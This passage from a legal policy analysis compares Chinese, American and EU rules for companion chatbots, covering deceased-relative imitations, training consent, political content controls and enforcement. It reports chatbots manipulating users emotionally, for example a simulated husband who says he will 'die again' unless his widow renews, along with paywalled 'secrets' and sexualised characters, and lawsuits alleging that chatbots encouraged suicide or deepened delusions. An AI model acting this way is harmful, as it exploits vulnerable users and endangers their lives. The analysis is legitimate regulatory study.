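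Under Article 7, anyone who used a person's sensitive personal information, such as their face or voice, to build a digital human would need that person's separate consent. Duan and colleagues explain that the digital human would have to be removed if the person withdrew consent. Article 13 would require a label containing the words "digital human" for as long as the figure is displayed, according to Huang Chunlin (黄春林), a lawyer who wrote a guide to the draft for retailers. The label would be a much stronger reminder than the companion measures require, because users could not dismiss it after the first message.

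The draft would not restore the ban for older users. Voice of China, a state radio channel, reported that the draft prohibits virtual relatives and partners only for minors.

Consent is hardest to apply when the person being imitated has died. According to Duan and colleagues, the draft has rules on using the "personality interests" of dead people. As Cheng (2025) explains in an article on AI "resurrection", close relatives can already seek remedies under China's Civil Code if someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent. This works well against a stranger who puts a dead man's face in an advertisement, but less well within a family, because the Civil Code gives his widow and children the same standing and they may disagree about whether to create an AI imitation of him.

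Few people have ever told their families whether they would want to be digitally revived, so the dead person's own wishes are usually unknown. Walsh (2023) quotes a bereaved Chinese father, Wu, who believed that his son "probably would have been willing."

These rules are not yet binding. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as "processing consultation" from that date.

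### The nearest American and European rules

The companion AI laws of California, New York, Oregon and Washington contain no duties specific to older users. Any age-specific duties in these laws concern young people. Other American laws protect older people, but mostly from financial loss.

U.S. federal law allows up to ten extra years in prison for telemarketing or email marketing fraud that targets people over 55. Someone who used a cloned voice in such a scheme could face this penalty. But a company that openly sells a simulated relative does not commit fraud merely because the product is absorbing.

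California's civil law on elder abuse is a closer equivalent. It protects people aged 65 or over and treats obtaining their property through "undue influence" as financial abuse. Undue influence means persuasion so excessive that it overcomes someone's free will and leads to an unfair result, and courts may consider whether the influencer used affection. If a chatbot imitating a woman's son persuaded her to buy expensive upgrades, she could argue that the company had obtained her money through undue influence. But the law would not help a woman who paid a fair price and became dependent on the chatbot.

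The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities includes those due to old age. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers or scams. The significant harm requirement still applies, so the ban would prohibit a predatory imitation of a relative but not imitation as such.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also takes age into account. If a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the decisions only of people who are vulnerable because of their age, authorities must judge it by its effect on an average member of that group rather than a typical younger adult. But like California's elder abuse law, the directive concerns commercial decisions, not attachment itself.

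### A widow of 75 wants to hear her husband

Suppose a 75-year-old widow gives a companion AI company her late husband's letters and voice messages and asks for a chatbot that speaks as he did. The chatbot has no face, and she knows that her husband is dead and that the voice is artificial.

The Chinese draft would have prohibited a chatbot that used a husband's recorded messages to imitate his voice for his older wife, even if both had consented and he had made the recordings for that purpose. It would have allowed her a chatbot that asked about her day in much the same way but in a stranger's voice.

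Under the final measures, the company may offer her the voice imitation. It must tell her that she is dealing with AI, warn her prominently about the risks, and remind her of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must also ask for an emergency contact, who might be her son. If he objects to the imitation of his father, he could try to bring a claim under the Civil Code, although his mother has the same standing. The digital human draft would add little even if the CAC adopted it unchanged, because its definition of a digital human excludes a voice without a face.

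This gap is odd because, as Duan and colleagues argue, text and voice companions often attract more emotional projection than visible ones, since users can imagine what is missing. The widow's chatbot may therefore be more absorbing than an animated portrait that would need a permanent label.

California also allows a chatbot to imitate a widow's dead husband. The operator needs a crisis protocol but need not remind her that the voice is artificial, since a reasonable person in her position would know. California protects a dead person's likeness for 70 years, but only if their name, voice or image had commercial value when they died or because of their death. The widow probably would not have to deal with the estate if her husband had been a bus driver, but she might if he had been an actor.

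From July 2027, SB 1119's rules for children could also apply to the 75-year-old widow if the operator does not determine its users' ages. In that case, the chatbot could not express romantic interest in her until the operator actually knew she was an adult. This would be absurd at her age, but she could avoid it by using a service that checks ages.

In the EU, the company is also allowed to provide the chatbot. It must tell the widow by the first interaction that she is talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules for it. The regulation does protect the widow and any living people her husband mentioned in his letters, so the company needs a legal basis for processing their data.

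A stricter European rule could apply when she tries to cancel. If the voice says he will "die again" unless she renews, the company is using her bereavement to influence a purchase, which could be an aggressive practice under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

### Protection and autonomy

The case for protection is strongest for people with dementia. A notice that the voice is artificial does little for someone who forgets it an hour later and waits for her husband to come home. Families might also use an avatar to conceal a death from a frail parent. Footage of a woman talking to a digital version of her dead son has renewed the debate in China, according to Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* (2026).

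Fraud is another reason for caution. Americans over 60 reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. Companion apps probably account for little of that, but if a company trains a chatbot to sound like a user's husband, a swindler who steals it would have an unusually effective tool for defrauding that user.

Walsh reports that the founder of Super Brain, a Chinese company that creates digital versions of the dead, does not work with people whom the product might harm. He gave the example of a woman who had attempted suicide after her daughter's death. This is sensible, but turning customers away loses a company money, so regulators should not rely on every founder to do it.

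Another argument against these imitations is that they violate dignity, whether or not they harm the user. Huang Jinquan, in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, lists violations of human dignity among the technology's ethical problems, alongside emotional dependence and privacy risks. A dead husband might have hated for a company to invent words for him, but that would be a reason to require his consent, whatever his widow's age.

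The argument from autonomy is that most 75-year-olds can make their own decisions. They can marry, sell a house and refuse medical treatment, so it is hard to justify forbidding them a conversation that a 50-year-old may have. People already keep dead relatives' letters and replay their voicemails. A chatbot goes further because it produces things the dead person never said, but a widow can understand that difference and still want to use one.

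Zhang Xinyu, a Super Brain customer, illustrates the possible benefit. The Star's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* (2026) reports that Zhang was depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer. She now has an avatar that looks and sounds like him. "I feel like dad's still here," she told China Daily (2025), which described video chats every evening. Roya News reports that friends warned her the comfort was illusory, but she replied that her feelings were real.

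Zhang is 47, so the draft's ban would not have applied to her. Her case is the best argument against an age limit, because if talking to a simulated parent is dangerous, it can also harm a grieving woman in her forties. Her 75-year-old mother may need such conversations more than she does if they are helpful.

Research on older people supports companionship in general more than it supports imitations of the dead. New York State's Office for the Aging gave a talking companion robot called ElliQ to several hundred older residents and announced in 2023 that loneliness among users had fallen by 95%. That figure comes from the programme itself, not a controlled trial.

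Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a more rigorous test in Australia, published in 2017, with 415 care home residents with dementia. Residents given a robotic seal called Paro were more engaged than those given the same seal with its robotic functions switched off. Paro also did better than usual care on some measures of pleasure and agitation, though the switched-off seal shared some of these advantages. Neither ElliQ nor Paro imitates a relative, so these results suggest that many older people could benefit from a companion that doesn't.

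The evidence therefore does not justify the draft's blanket ban, but Article 15's general guidance is too weak for the people most at risk. A better rule would cover simulated relatives for users of every age, prohibit the character from asking for money or promoting purchases, and require the provider to check that the user understands that the real relative is not speaking. The provider would need to repeat that check for someone with advancing dementia.

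The rule should also cover how the service ends. Article 20 of the final measures requires providers to tell users before closing a service or, if they cannot, to publish a notice promptly, but it sets no notice period. Users have already mourned such personas when Chinese platforms closed them. A widow should have several months' warning and a copy of her conversations, so that she does not lose the imitation of her husband's voice overnight.

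## Training data, private conversations and political content

A company whose chatbot imitates a widow's dead husband also holds everything she tells the chatbot. The Chinese draft limited what providers could do with such conversations and controlled the political content of training data and replies. Western law also limits the use of conversations, but no Western companion law has anything like the political controls.

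### Consent for training

Article 15 of the draft barred providers from training models on users' conversations or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation provided otherwise. "Separate consent", a term from China's Personal Information Protection Law, means that the user agrees specifically to this use, so accepting the whole privacy policy is not enough.

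Existing Chinese standards let companies collect conversations for training by default, provided users can opt out, and almost all companies train on them. The draft would have required companies to have users opt in first, which Singer and Sheehan called the most burdensome of its operating requirements. Most people leave default settings alone, so a company that had trained on nearly all its users' chats might have been able to use only a small share of them.

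Companion apps had a lot of conversation data that the training rule could stop them from using. Sixth Tone reports that Xingye, a character chat app, had 4.6 million monthly users in December 2025, and that people using Xingye or its overseas version spent more than 70 minutes a day on average. Developers can also learn from these conversations which replies keep people talking. Xin sees the training rule as a way to stop providers from using chats to get better at finding users' psychological weaknesses.

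Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would soften or remove the rule, and the CAC softened it. Under Article 16 of the final measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, providers need separate consent to train on conversation data only if it counts as sensitive personal information. They can still use other conversations under the older opt-out system.

Duan and colleagues warn that companies may have to change their opt-out systems, but they describe the consent duty as if it covered all data used to train human-like models. Latham & Watkins limit it to sensitive information, which fits the text of the measures better. The narrower rule adds less to existing law, because the Personal Information Protection Law already requires separate consent when companies rely on consent to process sensitive information. The measures mainly clarify that this requirement covers training.

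### When an intimate conversation is sensitive

Chinese privacy law treats personal information as sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. Examples in the law include health, religious belief, financial accounts and a person's movements. Sexuality is not listed, but exposing someone's sex life could plainly harm their dignity.

A message like "I've stopped taking my antidepressants" is sensitive, while "good night, sleep well" is not. A long conversation history can reveal much more than any single message. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic AI platforms, warns that others can infer intimate facts from chat logs. It also cites research in which people who were more attached to their AI partners tended to tell them more than they would tell a human partner, although some held back on certain topics. The most dependent users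 may therefore produce the most sensitive data.

The final measures do not specify whether a provider should judge sensitivity message by message or across a user's whole history. If it may judge each message, it can filter out the sensitive ones and train on the rest, but the filter will miss some. If it must judge the whole history, it will need consent from nearly everyone, because almost any regular user of a companion app will have disclosed something sensitive. The final rule would then be almost as strict for companion apps as the draft.

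In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules for sensitive data. Chinese regulators do not have to follow that judgment, but its reasoning suits companion chats well, since users can reveal sensitive information in the middle of small talk.

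Providers may try to avoid the rule by anonymizing the data, since Chinese privacy law does not treat truly anonymous information as personal. Removing names is not enough, because a story about being the only vet in a small town and losing a son to drowning would still identify the user to people who live there.

Consent also depends on who asks for it. A character could tell a user that it wants to learn from their conversations to understand the user better, and a devoted user would find that hard to refuse. Article 16 does not require providers to ask outside the conversation, though the ban on emotional manipulation might apply. A plain settings page would be a fairer place to ask.

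### Sharing, copying and deleting chats

Both the Chinese draft and the final measures prohibit providers from giving conversation data to third parties without explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. The draft also required a guardian's separate consent before a provider shared data collected in minor mode. The five agencies removed that requirement, but Article 17 of the final measures requires a guardian's consent for any processing of personal information about children under 14.

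The draft would let users delete their chat history, and the final measures also let them copy it, which could help someone change apps or save a record before a service closes. Deleting a conversation from an account does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and neither version requires the provider to retrain the model. This makes it more important that users can refuse training beforehand.

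The final Article 8 also prohibits content that induces users to reveal private or personal information, or tricks them into doing so. The equivalent item in the draft covered only "classified and sensitive" information. Read literally, the new wording could prohibit a companion from asking how a date went. Regulators more likely want to stop chatbots from extracting details such as bank account numbers, since a companion chatbot can't serve its purpose without asking personal questions.

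### The Replika decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. That basis can be consent, a contract with the user, or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for "special categories" of data, which include health, sex life, religion and political opinions. To train a model on such data from private chats, a company will usually need explicit consent.

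The main European case on companion data concerns Replika, which the American company Luka runs. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante was concerned that the app had no age filter and gave replies unsuitable for children. In June it suspended the order on several conditions, including a new privacy policy, an age gate and an easy way for users to exercise their data rights.

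According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka argued that its contract with users was the legal basis for processing their data. It denied collecting special-category data, saying that users shared such details spontaneously and so gave explicit consent.

That argument is weak. A man who tells his Replika that he has HIV has not clearly agreed to let Luka use that fact to develop a product. If typing something counted as explicit consent, Article 9 would protect almost nothing people write to a chatbot.

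Luka also said that, to improve its model, it collected users' reactions to individual replies, such as "love" or "offensive", their ratings of whole conversations, and short snippets for context. It said it removed names, email addresses and other identifiers and then shuffled the snippets, and it maintained that nobody could link the result to a person. Luka told the Garante that it did not use conversations for advertising.

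The Garante fined Luka €5 million. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* (2025), the Garante found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its uses of data, including developing its model. The privacy policy mentioned contract, consent and legal authorisation only vaguely, without linking them to particular uses. The Garante also faulted the policy's transparency and Luka's age checks.

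The decision leaves the question of intimate chats open. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lists six GDPR articles as the decision's legal references, but not Article 9, which the 2023 emergency order had cited. When it announced the fine, the Garante also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model. Luka's court challenge to the fine was still pending in May 2026.

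SAICC's blog article *Companionship without privacy* concludes that most AI companions are currently unlawful under European data protection rules. One contested decision cannot establish that, but other companies could easily have the same difficulty as Luka in naming a legal basis for each use of personal data.

China's final rule resembles the European one. Both require specific consent to train on sensitive data and leave room for an opt-out system for other data. The draft would have been stricter than the GDPR because it also required consent to train on ordinary conversations.

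### American limits on selling and advertising

Xin points out that California's and New York's companion laws contain no privacy rules of their own. Operators must follow general privacy laws, which vary by state. Federal law requires verifiable parental consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13, and New York has a separate law that also protects teenagers' data. California's general privacy law lets people delete their data, stop a company from selling it and limit the use of sensitive information, but adults mostly have to request these protections themselves.

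Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, includes privacy rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), suppliers may not sell or share identifiable health information that they gather from users, and may not advertise during a conversation unless they disclose the advertising. Gluck and Fryc also note a limit on sharing chat logs for advertising. These restrictions are sensible, because a chatbot could use what someone has said about their depression to recommend a supplement when they are most likely to buy it. But the law covers mental health chatbots, so a virtual girlfriend app that collects the same information may fall outside it.

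Washington's My Health My Data Act, a general law on health data, may cover more of these products. It applies to information about mental health, even when a company infers that information from other data, and requires the consumer's signed authorisation before a company can sell it. The Act would probably cover a user's description of panic attacks to a companion chatbot, but not a description of an affair.

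In 2026 more states considered adding privacy rules to chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists proposals ranging from encryption to bans on selling chat logs or using them for advertising. Bills in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont would have restricted training data, in some cases only data from minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions limits on data collection in a Maryland bill, HB 952. Gluck and Fryc's March tracker also listed Hawaii's SB 3001 as limiting the sharing of chat logs for advertising. The bill had passed only one chamber at the time and could still be changed before it became law.

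| Law | Training on conversations | Sharing and advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | Separate consent for all conversations | Explicit consent for sharing; a guardian's separate consent too for data from minor mode |
| Chinese final measures | Separate consent for sensitive information | Explicit consent for sharing |
| GDPR | Legal basis for all personal data; usually explicit consent for special categories | Same |
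| Utah, mental health chatbots | No specific rule | No sale or sharing of identifiable health information; no undisclosed advertising in chats |
| California, general privacy law | Users may limit some uses of sensitive information | Users may opt out of sale and of sharing for targeted advertising |

### Political content

The draft's political controls covered the model's replies and its training data. Article 7(1) prohibited content that endangered national security, damaged the nation's honour and interests, undermined ethnic unity, promoted illegal religious activities, or spread rumours that disrupted the economy and society. Article 10 required providers to train on datasets that fit "core socialist values" and reflected the best of traditional Chinese culture. Core socialist values are twelve ideals, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, that the Communist Party adopted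 in 2012.

The final measures have a longer list of banned content. Article 8(1) adds incitement to subvert state power or, in China Daily's wording, "the overthrow of the socialist system". It also adds separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, incitement of conflict between social groups, anything contrary to core socialist values, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that reject its own, such as those that belittle revolutionary heroes.

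Most of these additions repeat existing censorship duties. Article 4(1) of the 2023 generative AI rules already required all public chatbots to uphold core socialist values and avoid inciting subversion or separatism. The longer list goes slightly further by naming historical nihilism and conflict between groups, which that article does not mention.

The final text is narrower than the draft in two respects. The draft's bans covered both providers and users, while Article 8 covers only providers. Under Article 11, training data must still meet the requirements of core socialist values, but the article no longer mentions traditional culture. A provider whose model was trained mainly on modern or foreign text would have had trouble meeting the draft's requirement on traditional culture.

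Companies can test a model for political compliance more easily than for emotional manipulation. Under pass marks that the standards committee TC260 set in 2024, a generative AI model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from making a model refuse everything that sounds political.

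A companion may still fail people whose troubles are political. A woman whose brother died when the army cleared protesters from Beijing in June 1989 may want to talk about him on the anniversary. The provider has a strong reason to make the chatbot change the subject, so she would get sympathy for her loss but no conversation about how he died. The chatbot may be similarly cautious with someone who wants to pray with it, because the measures ban "illegal religious activities" without defining them.

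### Why Western laws have no counterpart

None of the American companion laws regulates a chatbot's political views, and the First Amendment would almost certainly bar one that did. American courts are most hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint over another. The Constitution also protects the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered "communist political propaganda" from abroad only to people who asked for it. A companion user could rely on that precedent even if the chatbot itself has no right to speak.

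The US federal government has more freedom to set political standards for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order may influence how companies build models they also sell to the public, but it does not prohibit anyone from offering a companion that is not politically neutral.

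European countries restrict more speech than the United States does. Several have laws that make Holocaust denial a crime, and these laws are the closest European parallel to China's ban on historical nihilism. But they protect the record of established atrocities rather than a ruling party's reputation, and they generally target public statements. The EU rules that may apply to companions don't require training data to reflect official political values.

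American courts could also strike down narrower rules under the First Amendment, including those meant to prevent suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the part of a state law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, although it upheld the ban on assisting one. The defendant had urged suicidal people online to kill themselves. A rule against chatbots encouraging suicide is easier to defend only if courts accept that regulating a company's product differs from regulating a person's speech.

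Duan and colleagues describe a Florida federal court's ruling in the case against Character.AI. The company sought dismissal, arguing that the First Amendment protects a language model's output. The court would not accept this argument at such an early stage, and let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

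Xin sees another obstacle to regulating how AI works in *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1999 appeal court decision that treated computer source code as speech. That precedent is weaker than Xin suggests, because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. *Moody v. NetChoice* is a stronger precedent, but the Supreme Court expressly left open how it would treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A companion that adapts to whatever keeps someone talking might be more like those algorithms than like a newspaper editor.

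Privacy laws can also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, objecting that the law singled out marketers while letting others use the same data. A ban on using chats for advertising could face the same objection, so a state would be safer limiting most uses of intimate conversations, with a few exceptions for purposes such as safety.

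### Reading private chats to protect people

Protecting users in distress requires analysing what they write, and even privacy regulators have asked for this kind of analysis. When Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, set its terms for Replika's return in 2023, it suggested that the app's developer, Luka, could scan users' language to find children who had lied about their age. Luka then built a system that asked users to confirm their age again if they said they were under 18.

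A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so checking the same message for signs of danger need not expose it to anyone new. Users lose more privacy when the company stores a label such as "suicidal", lets employees read the conversation or uses the result of the check for another purpose. Encryption and access controls, which both versions of the Chinese rules require, protect stored chats from outsiders but do not stop the provider from misusing them.

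In China, users have a further reason for distrust, because the provider also has to look for banned political content. The 2023 generative AI rules require it to report illegal content it finds, and to keep records of users who use the service for illegal activities and report them. A man who is desperate because officials demolished his house cannot know whether the system would treat him as a person in danger or as a political problem, and if he says nothing for that reason, the crisis protocol cannot help him.

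EU law does not require chatbot providers to look for suicidal users, so they cannot justify doing so as a legal duty. They can ask users for explicit consent. The GDPR also allows processing to protect someone's life. However, a record of suicide risk is health data, which can be processed on that ground only if the person is unable to consent. A law that required crisis detection and strictly limited the use of the results would give providers a firmer legal basis and users more protection.

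Consent rules can also make crisis detection harder to improve. Real conversations with suicidal users would be valuable training material, especially since companion apps recognise suicide plans so poorly, but they are among the most sensitive data a company holds. Nobody should have to decide about training during a crisis, so providers could ask users in advance, on a settings page, for permission to use such conversations only to improve safety. Alternatively, they could keep real conversations out of training and use dialogues written by clinicians, like those Rein and colleagues used in their tests.

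## Government review, lawsuits and penalties

Outsiders can rarely see how a company handles private conversations or whether its crisis detection works, so someone needs the power to hold it accountable for both. In China, that power belongs mainly to the provincial internet regulator, which receives a report from each provider. The American states rely more on lawsuits by public prosecutors and injured users, and the EU relies mostly on regulators that can impose fines.

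### The Chinese safety assessment

The draft and the final measures have nearly the same review system. Under Article 22 of the final measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the internet regulator of its province in any of these situations:

- The provider launches a human-like interactive service or adds such functions to an existing one.
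- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- A safety risk could affect national security or the public interest.

The CAC can add other situations that require an assessment, and it or the provincial regulator can order one at any time. A new app needs an assessment even if it has only 500 users, and another if it grows past a user threshold.

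The provider must examine its safeguards, training data, handling of users in crisis, protections for minors and older people, and response to complaints. It must also report its number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and whether it has fixed any serious problems that it or the regulator found.

Providers assess themselves, and the measures set no pass mark. The measures also do not require an outside auditor, whereas California's SB 1119 will require one for larger operators. Latham & Watkins advise that the provider must submit its report before launch, but the measures do not expressly require the provider to wait for the regulator's approval.

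Every year the provincial regulator must review the reports on paper and check the facts. If a provider has not carried out its assessment properly, the regulator must order a new one by a deadline and may inspect the provider's premises if it thinks this necessary.

Some companies also face an ethics review. According to Latham & Watkins, rules that Chinese agencies issued on 20 March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Experts must further review certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health, which could well include a companion designed to lift a user's mood.

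This system has the advantage of giving the regulator information before anyone is hurt. An American prosecutor would usually have to open an investigation to learn how long teenagers spend on an app. But a provider has a strong incentive to describe its crisis detection favourably, and an official who reads the report without testing the product may not notice any exaggeration. The measures also do not require anyone to publish the reports, so researchers and parents cannot check them.

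### Filing, app stores and the sandbox

Providers must also follow the filing rules in China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. They must register basic facts about the service and its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch. The regulator checks the filings every year. A company that has already filed may need to update its entry when it adds a companion.

App stores help enforce both duties. Under Article 25, a store must check the safety assessment and filing of any app that offers human-like interaction. If the app breaks the rules, the store must act, for example by refusing to list it, adding a warning, suspending it or removing it. This strengthens the provincial review of paperwork, because a phone app that no store will carry gets few new users. A companion that runs only on a website may avoid the check. The companion laws of California, New York,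 Oregon and Washington do not require app stores to do this.

The measures also encourage providers to test their products in a "sandbox", a controlled environment for trying out new technology. The CAC and other agencies are to guide its construction. Article 28 does not promise providers who use the sandbox any protection from penalties. The EU's AI Act exempts a company from administrative fines under the Act if it follows an official sandbox's plan and guidance in good faith.

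If a service poses a fairly large safety risk or an incident occurs, officials can summon the company's legal representative or chief manager, and the company must then correct the problem. This meeting is called *yuetan* (约谈), roughly "a talk by appointment". It can happen within days of a news report, whereas a lawsuit usually takes months or years.

Providers must give users a simple way to complain and must set deadlines for their own replies. A Beijing Daily reporter called the number that the companion app Xingye listed for harmful content and reached a recording that the line was out of service (北京日报, 2026, *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地*).

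### The standard for companion AI

The value of a self-assessment depends on the test it uses, and TC260's companion standard was apparently not ready when the measures took effect. That day, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards were among the next steps.

Companies started without the kind of detailed instructions they had for labelling AI-generated content. Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报, 2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, that the greatest difficulty was that it was unclear when a provider must intervene.

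Until TC260 specifies what evidence is sufficient, one province might accept a written description of the crisis protocol, while another might ask for results from simulated conversations.

### Why the Chinese fines are so low

The draft set no fines of its own and relied on penalties in other laws. Where those laws set none, the authorities could warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. They could suspend the service if the provider refused or the case was serious.

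Article 30 of the final measures keeps this sequence and adds fines. If a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, the authorities must order it to stop the service and may fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine is between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins estimates the two maximum fines at about $15,000 and $30,000.

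The measures are a departmental rule, and a 2021 State Council notice generally limits new fines in such rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation affects life and health and causes harm. The five agencies set the highest fines they could without a law or an administrative regulation, so the amounts do not show that the CAC considers the violations minor.

The fines in China's draft rules apply only where other laws set no penalty, so a companion company could pay more under another law. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious violation can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company that trained its model on users' medical disclosures without consent could therefore face a far larger fine than one that failed to show the two-hour reminder.

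### Enforcement and service changes since July 2026

The largest change so far is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew companion features. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba planned to disable its human-like and user-made characters on 10 July, five days before the deadline, and that users would lose their earlier conversations. ByteDance gave users until 15 October to view their data. One user, a 24-year-old named Li, told Fortune (2026) it was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents".

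ByteDance's notice to users mentioned only product adjustments. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed high compliance costs and uncertain risks in an interview with National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*). Zhang gave Southern Metropolis Daily two reasons: users had created too many characters for a platform to check one by one, and an apparently harmless work tool could turn into an emotional companion during a conversation.

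A fine of 200,000 yuan would matter little to ByteDance. The company had more to fear from an order to suspend a service, or from official attention to its main assistant, which it would rather market as a work tool.

Some smaller apps began to change before July, after Southern Metropolis Daily tested them in April and May and found sexualised characters and a minor mode that users could skip. The internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had the app EchoMe withdrawn from stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its whole service on 21 May. By mid-July, MoMood users under 18 had to give a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or informational chats about managing emotions. Local regulators, the newspaper's tests and older rules on harmful content all contributed to these changes, so they cannot be attributed to the new measures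 alone.

On and after 15 July, Beijing Daily found that another app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机), had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. It also found AI labels in small grey type that was nearly invisible against the background. After about ten exchanges with one Xingye character, a message appeared about new "secrets", which cost the equivalent of 4 yuan to read.

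On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), the first phase targeted AI apps that created harmful characters or produced suggestive content, among other problems. In the second, officials were to check how users enter and leave minor mode and whether app stores' sections for minors contained unsuitable apps. Tian Feng, a commentator, told the newspaper that a separate campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 unlawful AI characters.

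No fine under the companion measures is widely known, but this is only weak evidence that there have been none, because local regulators do not publicise every penalty. Chinese internet regulators also often use milder sanctions first. In April 2026 they punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists the measures as inquiries, correction orders and warnings. The regulators also penalised the individuals responsible.

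### Who can sue in the American states

California and Oregon let users sue companies that violate their chatbot laws. According to Gluck, a person injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can win actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as legal fees and a court order against the company. Oregon's remedies, which start on 1 January 2027, are almost identical, but a user there must show a loss of money or property or some other injury.

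The fixed sum makes small cases worth bringing, because the harm from a missing notice is hard to value in money. But a user still has to show that the violation caused an injury. Someone who was shown no notice but already knew that the companion was software and suffered no loss would probably recover nothing. Many apps also require users to settle disputes individually in private arbitration, which makes it harder to combine thousands of small claims. Minors, however, can often cancel such agreements.

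Washington treats a violation of its new chatbot law as an unfair or deceptive practice under its older Consumer Protection Act. The new law sets no fixed damages, although Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Washington among the states that have them. Under the older Act, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury to "business or property" and can recover actual damages, which a court may triple up to a limit of $25,000. A teenager could sue under this Act over subscription fees, but not over distress the chatbot caused. The attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation without finding an injured customer.

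New York's attorney general enforces the state's companion law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. Users cannot sue under that law. From July 2027, California's SB 1119, which covers children, will let public prosecutors seek civil penalties and will also allow limited private suits.

### The Character.AI and OpenAI cases

The best-known lawsuits did not depend on any of these statutes. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She relied on older kinds of claim, including negligence, wrongful death and product liability. The court let most of her case proceed in May 2025.

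In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused any of the deaths. The settlement left other companies with little guidance on how a court would judge a companion chatbot's design.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. If that count is correct, it shows the limits of laws that only require a referral, since a chatbot can refer someone repeatedly and still give harmful answers in between. The case had not reached trial by early 2026.

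Seven more lawsuits were filed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Dong and Wang, the suit alleges that ChatGPT deepened her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. The claim concerns harm to someone who had never used the chatbot, a danger that companion laws hardly address.

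State prosecutors can also use general consumer law. Kentucky had no companion chatbot statute when its attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled the public about safety.

Companies changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped minors from using open-ended chat two months later. The lawsuits were probably one reason, along with bad publicity and the threat of new laws. A lawsuit can therefore affect a product long before a verdict, but these families sued only after a relative had died.

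### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its inquiry in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children, made money from engagement and enforced their age limits. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, Zhang Ying (张颖, 2026) links the inquiry to the suicides of American teenagers.

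The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, though it can use what it learns in later investigations. Its questions resemble those in the safety assessment that a Chinese provider must complete at launch, but the companies that received the orders already had millions of users.

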